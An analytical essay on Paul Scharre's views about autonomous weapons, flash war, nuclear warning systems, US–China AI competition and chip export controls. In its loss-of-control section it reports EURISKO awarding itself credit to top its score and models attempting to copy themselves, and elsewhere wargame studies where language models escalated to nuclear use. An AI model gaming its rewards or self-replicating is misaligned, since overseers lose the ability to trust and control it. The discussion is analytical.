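Unlike friendly fire, escalation requires an opponent who reacts. Scharre uses the term "flash war" for escalation driven by automated systems that react to each other faster than people can intervene. He set out the idea in *Army of None*, his doctoral thesis and a 2018 essay for Foreign Policy, *A Million Mistakes a Second*.

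Scharre compares the risk to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Official investigators found that one program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell, and that high-speed trading programs had then driven prices down further. Other researchers dispute that account, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Trading firms hide their algorithms from competitors, so nobody can test in advance how the algorithms will interact, and rival armed forces would have the same problem.

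Exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. But as Scharre told the Carnegie Council in 2018, "There is no referee to call time-out in war."

In the extreme case, combat would become too fast for humans to control, a point some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity". In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice on global problems, Scharre imagined thousands of drones on each side. Commanders would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to direct the fighting. He does not know how anyone would end such a war.

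The comparison with markets is weaker for ships and missiles than for software. Scharre conceded in 2018 that a physical flash war was "probably not that plausible", because machines need time to move through air or water, which gives people some time to react. In 2025 he estimated that an exchange of missiles would take hours and a ground invasion at least days.

Scharre is more convincing about a slower danger from physical weapons, in which American and Chinese drones in the South China Sea might collide or open fire and neither government would know whether the other had meant it. A human captain can follow an order as vague as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", and Scharre is unsure that software could. But he does not expect such an incident to cause a full-scale war unless leaders wanted an excuse, and he told 80,000 Hours that there are no real historical examples of accidental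 wars. On his account, automation is more likely to worsen an existing crisis than to start a war without one.

Software that advises leaders could also start or widen a war by accident. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional account in which US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange that nobody can fully explain afterwards, although neither side has used fully autonomous weapons. The story is not evidence of how likely this is, but a treaty limited to weapons would not cover such software.

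*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) describes how autonomous weapons could lead to war without an accident. If machines replace soldiers, leaders lose fewer of their own people at first, and attacking does them less political damage. Scharre doubts that wars between robots would be bloodless. He cites as a caution the Gatling gun, whose inventor hoped it would save lives by reducing the number of soldiers needed. Even if he is right, leaders could still start a war because they wrongly expected few casualties.

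### Why he expects it first in cyberspace

Computer networks lack the physical delays that make a flash war unlikely at sea or in the air. Scharre's early example is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It spread to networks with no internet connection, where its makers could not control it, and released its payload on its own when it found its target.

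His other case is DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs searched software for flaws, repaired their own software and attacked their rivals' software without human help. The Pentagon later used technology from the winning team to protect its networks.

Both cases show that software can attack without a person directing it, but neither shows escalation. Stuxnet did not set off a battle between automated systems, and the contest had rules and organisers. Scharre expects attackers to take more risks with unpredictable AI than defenders, who might fear that a defensive system would lock out their own staff. He also thinks AI could favour defenders by finding flaws before attackers do, or by writing code with fewer flaws. Even a very fast cyberattack would lead to a shooting war only if a government, or a weapon it had already released, responded with force.

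### Would armed forces hand over control?

Scharre repeats a question from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked what the United States should do if its competitors built "Terminators" whose decisions were worse but faster. If waiting for human approval means losing, the pressure for speed may lead each side to give up control without wanting to.

So far, armed forces have often been reluctant to adopt autonomous weapons. The X-47B, an experimental Navy drone, landed on an aircraft carrier by itself and might have led to a stealth combat aircraft. Scharre says the Navy shelved it because its pilots did not want it, and instead built a robotic aircraft for refuelling, a job pilots were not keen to keep. In the 1980s the Navy also had a Tomahawk missile that could search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. It withdrew the missile in the 1990s, partly because crews had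 little reason to fire an expensive weapon at ships they had not located. That objection does not apply to a drone that can return if it finds no target.

*AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 study from the American military research organisation CNA, argues that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook how armed forces use them as part of a larger process for applying force. It rates the resulting risk to civilians and friendly troops as low. That is a fair answer to people who picture a robot roaming alone, but it is less reassuring when a force is losing and its communications have failed.

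### What simulated crises can show

The RAND Corporation's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an early test of the idea, a wargame set in a future East Asian crisis between China and the United States and its allies. To signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy their forces had, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that such escalation is conceivable but not how likely it is.

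Researchers have since tested language models as decision-makers. In 2025 a team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts, and found large differences in how readily the models recommended escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games.

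These results are a reason to worry about letting a chatbot advise a president, but they are only indirect evidence about flash war. A model playing a head of state is doing a different job from the software in a missile battery. The models may also be imitating the fiction and strategic theory in their training data, and different instructions or options could change their choices. Human players know that nobody will die. Financial markets involve real algorithms and real losses, but regulators oversee them and exchanges can cancel trades. None of this evidence yields a probability of war, because no two states have yet fought with largely automated forces.

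### Nuclear warning and the case for a sceptical machine

Nuclear forces face what specialists call the "always/never" dilemma. The weapons must always launch on a valid order and never without one, but safeguards against an unauthorised launch can also obstruct an authorised one. Scharre accepts that automation could help meet both requirements, and that it could give leaders more time and better information after a warning. For example, he would use image recognition to track mobile missile launchers.

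Scharre would not want a machine to judge whether an attack was under way, and his main example is from 26 September 1983. A Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack. Petrov distrusted the new system and thought five missiles made no sense as a first strike. Ground radars detected nothing. He reported a malfunction, although he later put the odds of a real attack at about even. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Scharre says that an automated system would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". But nobody knows how Petrov's superiors would have reacted to a report of an attack, and another officer might also have reported an attack.

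Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, objected that modern language models understand the stakes and might reason as Petrov did. Scharre agreed that they might, but asked how reliably. There is no training data for a surprise nuclear attack, and engineers cannot test a warning system against real attacks the way they can test a car on real roads. Bad data can also corrupt such a system. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built one called VRYAN to predict an American attack, and KGB officers, whose superiors judged them on how much they reported, fed it worthless information.

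He favours using an AI trained to argue that an alarm is false. It might suggest that someone had loaded a training tape, or that the "missile" was a scientific rocket. People would still decide whether to launch, and the AI's bias would make a hasty launch less likely. But it would also argue that a real attack was a false alarm, so officers would have to learn how much weight to give its arguments without ever having seen a real attack.

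AI could destabilize nuclear deterrence even if it had no role in launch decisions. Better sensors might make a country fear that an enemy could find and destroy all its missiles at once. Scharre considers such a strike extremely unlikely to succeed, but thinks the fear of one probably explains part of China's nuclear build-up.

### Agreements that rivals might keep

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Scharre and Horowitz recommended confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of accidental conflict without a treaty. They suggested shared standards for testing, visible markings on autonomous vehicles, areas those vehicles would avoid, and an agreement on how they should behave near one another. They based the last idea on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Such rules would probably collapse in wartime, but Scharre intends them for confrontations in which neither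 side wants a war. He also wants armed forces to build "human circuit breakers" into their systems, so that an operation stops at a set limit unless a person tells it to continue.

Diplomacy has gone furthest on human control of nuclear weapons. Scharre had told the Harvard International Review that a public promise to keep people in charge of launch decisions was "a pretty low bar", and that neither China nor Russia had made one. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar statements. Scharre would like Russia to join them, and all five governments to specify which uses of AI the promise rules out.

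Nobody can easily check whether they comply. Satellites can count missile silos, but the role of a person in a launch decision depends on software and procedures that no nuclear power will show to a rival. Scharre replies that the United States should keep this promise whatever others do, just as it has renounced biological weapons despite suspecting that other countries have secret programmes. This argument works for nuclear launch, because automating it would be reckless even if a rival had done so, but it works less well for conventional weapons, where cheating might bring a real advantage.

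### His timetable a year on

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre expected isolated uses of autonomous weapons within five to ten years, and small swarms and wider use in 15 to 20. He thought something like a battlefield singularity might come in 30 to 40 years, and that cyberspace would move much faster.

The first stage came early, and may already have begun when Scharre gave the interview. The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia happened nine months after the interview, and Russia's V2U was in service before it, though people dispute how autonomous either weapon was. The Wall Street Journal also reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops were using small drone swarms. Occasional use is still well short of the routine use Scharre forecast for his second stage, and nothing in Ukraine resembles a war too fast for people to direct.

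His longer dates depend mostly on how slowly armed forces change, since he considers adoption a bigger obstacle than technology. War tends to speed up adoption. He also says that AI keeps surprising him and that some things he had expected by 2040 are happening now, so the 30-to-40-year figure is a loose guess.

### Loss of control

In *Army of None*, Scharre took the idea of AI escaping human control seriously but doubted the more dramatic versions. He described EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s meant to discover good rules for playing a game. One of its rules earned the top score by assigning itself credit for other rules. He concluded that even if general AI proved "a mirage", a narrow system could be dangerous if it had power, pursued the wrong goal and did not respond to correction.

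By 2025 Scharre thought it "kind of bonkers" to deny that general AI could transform society within a few decades. He still wants anyone who predicts an AI takeover to explain how it would happen, given the limits on what software can do in the physical world. He worries more about malware that adapts by itself and biological weapons designed with AI than about drone swarms. He told 80,000 Hours that malware could already copy itself and seize computing power. Models sometimes tried to copy themselves too, he said, but were not yet good enough at software engineering to do it well. Models have become considerably better at software engineering in the year since.

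## Can the United States stay ahead of China in AI?

Scharre used to think the United States had a lead over China that it could keep, but he now thinks it barely has one. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) he treated AI as a new industrial revolution and argued that data, computing power, talent and institutions would decide which countries gained from it. By June 2026 he was describing American and Chinese AI as roughly equal, and he expected the advantage to go to whichever armed forces learned to use it first.

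### The four resources

In a 2023 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, Scharre disputed the common assumption that China must have an advantage in data because it has more internet users and a government that ignores privacy. Companies can learn from users in any country, and Facebook and YouTube each had more than two billion users, while WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, had 1.2 billion. The Chinese government also restricts what data Chinese companies may collect, partly because it does not want anyone else to have its powers of surveillance. Data gathered for one purpose rarely helps with another. For example, a large collection of Chinese faces is little help in recognising people of other ethnicities and no help in flying a fighter jet.

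Scharre thought the American position was strongest in compute. Factories in Taiwan made 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, but they relied on American technology. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled 90 per cent of the market for chip-making equipment, and a single Dutch company, ASML, made the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The three governments, acting together, could therefore deny China the equipment to make leading chips. No government has similar control over algorithms, which spread quickly. Without the hardware, he said, China "simply can't compete in the most advanced AI capability".

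China produces more top AI researchers than any other country but loses many of them, Scharre pointed out. In a 2023 essay for TIME, *To Stay Ahead on AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China*, he wrote that over half of China's best AI undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school, and that over 90 per cent of those who took doctorates there stayed. He wanted better screening against espionage, but thought that cutting off the flow of Chinese talent would be one of the worst mistakes Washington could make. The United States, with 330 million people, cannot match a country of 1.4 billion if it recruits only at home. The American advantage in attracting talent depends on immigration policy and on whether Chinese scientists still feel welcome, so it could disappear faster than a lead in chip-making.

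Institutions turn the other three resources into something useful. Americans invented the aeroplane, but by the Second World War this gave their country no meaningful advantage. Britain had the technology for aircraft carriers but fell behind Japan and the United States because its armed services quarrelled over who should run naval aviation. Scharre sees similar obstacles in the Pentagon. One machine-learning start-up told him that one of its first hires had to be a compliance officer. It eventually sold itself to a large defence contractor that could handle the paperwork.

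### What he fears from a Chinese lead

Apart from military power, Scharre thinks the main stake is how governments will use AI on their own citizens. By his 2023 figures, China had half of the world's billion surveillance cameras, and its authorities were combining face, voice and gait recognition with location data from phones. Eighty countries had bought Chinese policing and surveillance technology. Some were also copying the laws and norms that went with it, which worried him more than the sales.

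Scharre argues that leading in AI would help democracies set different norms. The connection is looser than he suggests, because governments can still buy Chinese cameras even if American chatbots are better. In the review *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, Siddarth (2023) found that his book develops the threat more fully than the alternative. Scharre calls on democracies to offer a positive agenda for governing AI, but in her view he neglects the power of a few private companies, the effect on workers, and how the public could have a say.

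### Why he says there is no arms race

Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two rivals of comparable strength drive each other to increase military spending abnormally fast. That means growth of more than 10 per cent a year, where 4 or 5 per cent is usual. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Doubling that sum in a year would have raised the total budget by only about 0.7 per cent. In the 80,000 Hours interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share of the budget at about 1 per cent.

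The definition leaves out private companies, which spend most of the money. Scharre replied in 2021 that counting their spending would weaken the case for an *arms* race, since companies mostly aren't building weapons. That was reasonable at the time, but he now argues that a country's total compute will determine its strength. If he is right, the hundreds of billions that companies are spending on data centres matter more than the Pentagon's AI budget.

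Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", for a situation in which one state's attempt to make itself safer makes others less safe, so they respond and everyone may end up worse off. In *Killer Apps*, a 2019 essay for Foreign Affairs, he wrote that the real danger was that the perception of a race would "prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems", not that a country would fall behind.

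His best example of such haste is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. While developing it, the US military carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. AI also brings its own kinds of failure. For one Pentagon project, engineers trained a system to detect people walking, then challenged a group of Marines to reach it undetected. All of them succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, one hid under a cardboard box, and another covered himself in fir branches.

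All this is hard to reconcile with his calls to beat China. In 2021 he urged governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race" because it might encourage others to skimp on testing. In 2023 his book described a "race" to lead in AI, and he published an essay headlined *America Can Win the AI Race*, though editors often choose headlines. The positions are compatible in principle, since a country can attract researchers and protect its lead in chips without sending untested weapons to its troops.

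In practice they conflict. In 2026 he welcomed a Pentagon board that meets monthly to waive internal restrictions on AI, and urged a wartime pace and more tolerance of mistakes. He also asked for guardrails, training and testing, but a lead of a few months leaves little time for them. He does recognise the problem. He told TIME for a 2023 profile that he worried about accidents with powerful AI, and admitted that most of the national security establishment puts staying ahead first.

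Other critics think the idea of a race distorts policy however it is defined. Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better. People can also use the slogan to justify opposite policies. Hawks cite the race as a reason to keep chips from China, while David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited it as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*.

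### Near parity and the contest over adoption

In *Losing the War of the Future*, a June 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, Scharre wrote that the best Chinese models were only a few months behind the best American ones. He blamed adversarial distillation, in which a company puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model, against the rival's terms of service, and trains its own model on the answers at a fraction of the original cost. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large campaigns of this kind. Scharre named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as Chinese companies that benefit, and said the technique "functionally negates" the American advantage in the most advanced capabilities.

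Distillation cannot be the whole explanation, because Scharre said on the 2023 podcast, well before American companies reported these campaigns, that China was often only a few months behind. His estimate of the gap has hardly changed, but by his own account he was wrong to predict that China could not compete at the frontier without the best chips. Still, distillation explains how Chinese firms keep up better than it would explain their moving ahead, since a company that only copies its rival will always be behind it.

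Scharre thinks near parity is common in war. He cites the scholar Stephen Biddle, who found that the gap in military technology between opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 averaged less than three years. How each side used its weapons mattered more. Scharre told Rodriguez that the United States and China were in an "adoption competition".

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies most benefit the country that spreads them most widely, which may not be the one that invents them. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by training large numbers of ordinary engineers and spreading machine tools across its industries. Ding thinks China is worse at spreading technology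 than at inventing it, so the usual rankings of papers and patents overstate its strength.

Ding and Scharre agree that invention is not enough. Drawing on history, Ding favours technical education and patience, because diffusion takes decades. Scharre is thinking about a war that might come sooner, and he still wants to slow China down.

### Cheap drones

Drones are Scharre's main evidence that the Pentagon adopts technology too slowly. In *The Coming Swarm* (2014), a report for CNAS, he argued that the American military was buying fewer and fewer ships and aircraft at rising cost, and that cheap uncrewed vehicles could restore its numbers. A force of many cheap machines can keep fighting after losses that would cripple a force of a few expensive ones.

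Twelve years later, according to Scharre (2026), Ukraine makes four million drones a year, 80 times the 50,000 that the US Army is buying. Replicator, a Pentagon programme started in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, delivered only hundreds. The drone comparison is a little unfair, since it sets the output of a whole country at war against purchases by one branch of a military, but Scharre points out that the American economy is 140 times the size of Ukraine's. He was right about the value of having large numbers of cheap systems, and other countries have made far more use of them.

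Scharre blames the Pentagon's habit of ordering small numbers of very advanced weapons, and the dominance of the Chinese company DJI in small commercial drones. He says the Pentagon is right to avoid depending on DJI, but that it therefore pays far more for American models, many of which still contain Chinese parts. The Pentagon now plans to spend over $1 billion on 340,000 drones by 2027, or roughly $3,000 each. The Army wants at least a million by 2028, but the industry to build them at that scale does not yet exist.

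Defending against drones has the same problem. When American forces shoot down a $35,000 Iranian Shahed with a $4 million Patriot missile, they spend more than a hundred times what the attacker did. Newer interceptors cost as little as $15,000, but the military does not have enough of them.

Scharre expects the next step to be swarms of drones that coordinate with each other. They could hunt moving targets, attack from many directions at once or relay communications through jamming. Today a pilot usually flies one drone, so the supply of trained pilots limits how many drones can fight. Many Ukrainian drones can already steer themselves over the last few hundred metres if jamming breaks the link, though this is far less than a swarm would have to do. Armed forces would also have to work out what orders to give a swarm, which is partly why Scharre treats swarming as a problem of organisation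 as well as engineering.

### The dispute over chips

Scharre considers export controls the most powerful tool Washington has for slowing Chinese AI. In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened them by approving sales to China of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, with the US government taking a 25 per cent cut. Scharre wants the ban restored because chips are scarce and he counts each one sold to China as a loss for the United States. He also wants Japan and the Netherlands to tighten controls on chip-making equipment, since Chinese factories have kept improving with older machines.

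In 2023 he took nearly the opposite view of chip sales, arguing in Foreign Policy's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* that the Biden administration's ban was "a mistake". He supported restrictions on equipment but wanted Chinese companies to keep buying foreign chips, with exceptions for the military and human rights abusers. He argued that this would have kept them dependent on technology that Washington could cut off in a crisis, while a ban would push China to make its own.

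Nvidia argues, much as Scharre did before changing his mind, that if American companies leave China, Chinese customers will buy from Chinese chip-makers, which will use the money to improve. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called export control "a failure" in May 2025, according to *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025). *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes his April 2026 statement that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

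China was already trying to escape dependence, which weakens this case. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Beijing seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign firms as its own become more capable. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, told Congress that China's inability to make advanced chips in quantity was the main thing preventing it from overtaking the United States. If so, selling China those chips would relieve the shortage without winning much loyalty.

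The H200's sales in China support that. In July a US official told Congress that "very few" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company had to keep most of its allowance, up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. Because the Chinese government already rations its companies' purchases in this way, it is not very vulnerable to a US threat to stop selling.

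Sales then rose before stopping. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported. For now Scharre has much of the result he wanted, but Nvidia's decision is easier to reverse than a ban would be.

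Two days later, a new federal rule took effect that addresses a different gap, Chinese companies' ability to rent abroad the chips they could not import. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt from this requirement.

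### Whether compute still matters

Scharre admits that chip controls do little against distillation. He would deal with copying separately, by sanctioning the companies responsible and protecting American firms from antitrust suits when they share information about it. He defends chip controls because a country needs chips to run models as well as to train them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries have the same model and each copy needs eight chips. A country with eight million chips can run a million copies and get ten times as much work done as a country with 800,000 chips, which can run only 100,000.

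This is convincing for an economy or for scientific research, where more copies mean more work done, but less so for armed forces. Analysing intelligence and planning strikes would probably take a small share of a large country's chips, and Beijing could give its military priority. Drones need even less computing power, and the Zaporizhzhia attack used cheap Nvidia computers. Chip controls therefore probably hold back Chinese companies more than the Chinese military, which is the opposite of what Scharre most wants.

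But his aim is modest. He thinks controls, action against distillation and delays in releasing the most dangerous models might stretch a three-month lead to 18 months. The three-month figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated in October 2025 how far freely downloadable models trailed the best ones. The 18-month figure matches the upper end of a forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted how long the best hacking abilities would take to become widely available. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that a lead could grow sixfold. But even a few extra months would help the people who repair vulnerable software.

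### From Project Maven to Anthropic

The Pentagon cannot use an American lead in AI unless American companies will work with it. In 2018, after employees protested, Google stopped work on Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone video. Scharre said in 2023 that military leaders panicked, but that start-ups rushed to work with the military and all the large technology companies, including Google, were soon doing so too. He partly credits the Pentagon, which courted the industry and published ethical principles that addressed many researchers' concerns. Maven's successor, run by the software company Palantir, now includes language models. In the war with Iran from February to April 2026, American forces used AI to rank targets and plan strikes.

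Just before that war, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because it wanted the company's models available for "any lawful use", while Anthropic wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Bloomberg's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a podcast with Scharre, noted reports that the military had still used Anthropic's technology at the start of the war.

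The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments decide how to fight within the law, and that a commander should not discover during an operation that a supplier has forbidden it. Anthropic also had reason for concern, because American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include them. Scharre agrees that the military must have the best AI, but says that its leaders "mismanaged this crisis" and that coercion will not produce cooperation. More than 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands, and in April over 600 at Google asked the company to refuse all classified work.

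Signing a protest letter is not the same as resigning, and the protests over Maven did little lasting damage. But when a company withdrew in 2018, the Pentagon tried to win the industry back, whereas in 2026 it punished a company that was willing to do most of what it asked. Other suppliers may remember that when they negotiate their own contracts.

### Regulating AI through compute

Scharre would also use chips to regulate the most powerful models. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2024 report for CNAS, he projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers might train a model with about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Better algorithms would also get more out of each calculation, and if they became a thousand times more efficient, the effective increase in compute would be a millionfold.

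OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. At the same price per calculation, a model with 1,000 times the compute would cost over $100 billion. Better chips would reduce the cost, but very few organisations could afford such a model. But matching an existing model gets cheaper over time, so abilities that only the richest companies can afford at first will later spread to many others.

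For a limited period, governments need to watch only a few developers. Compute is the easiest input to control, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. A government could restrict who buys large numbers of chips and set safety requirements for any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. But a fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same abilities with less compute. A company that copies a leading model through distillation may also get most of that model's abilities from a training run too small to fall under the rules.
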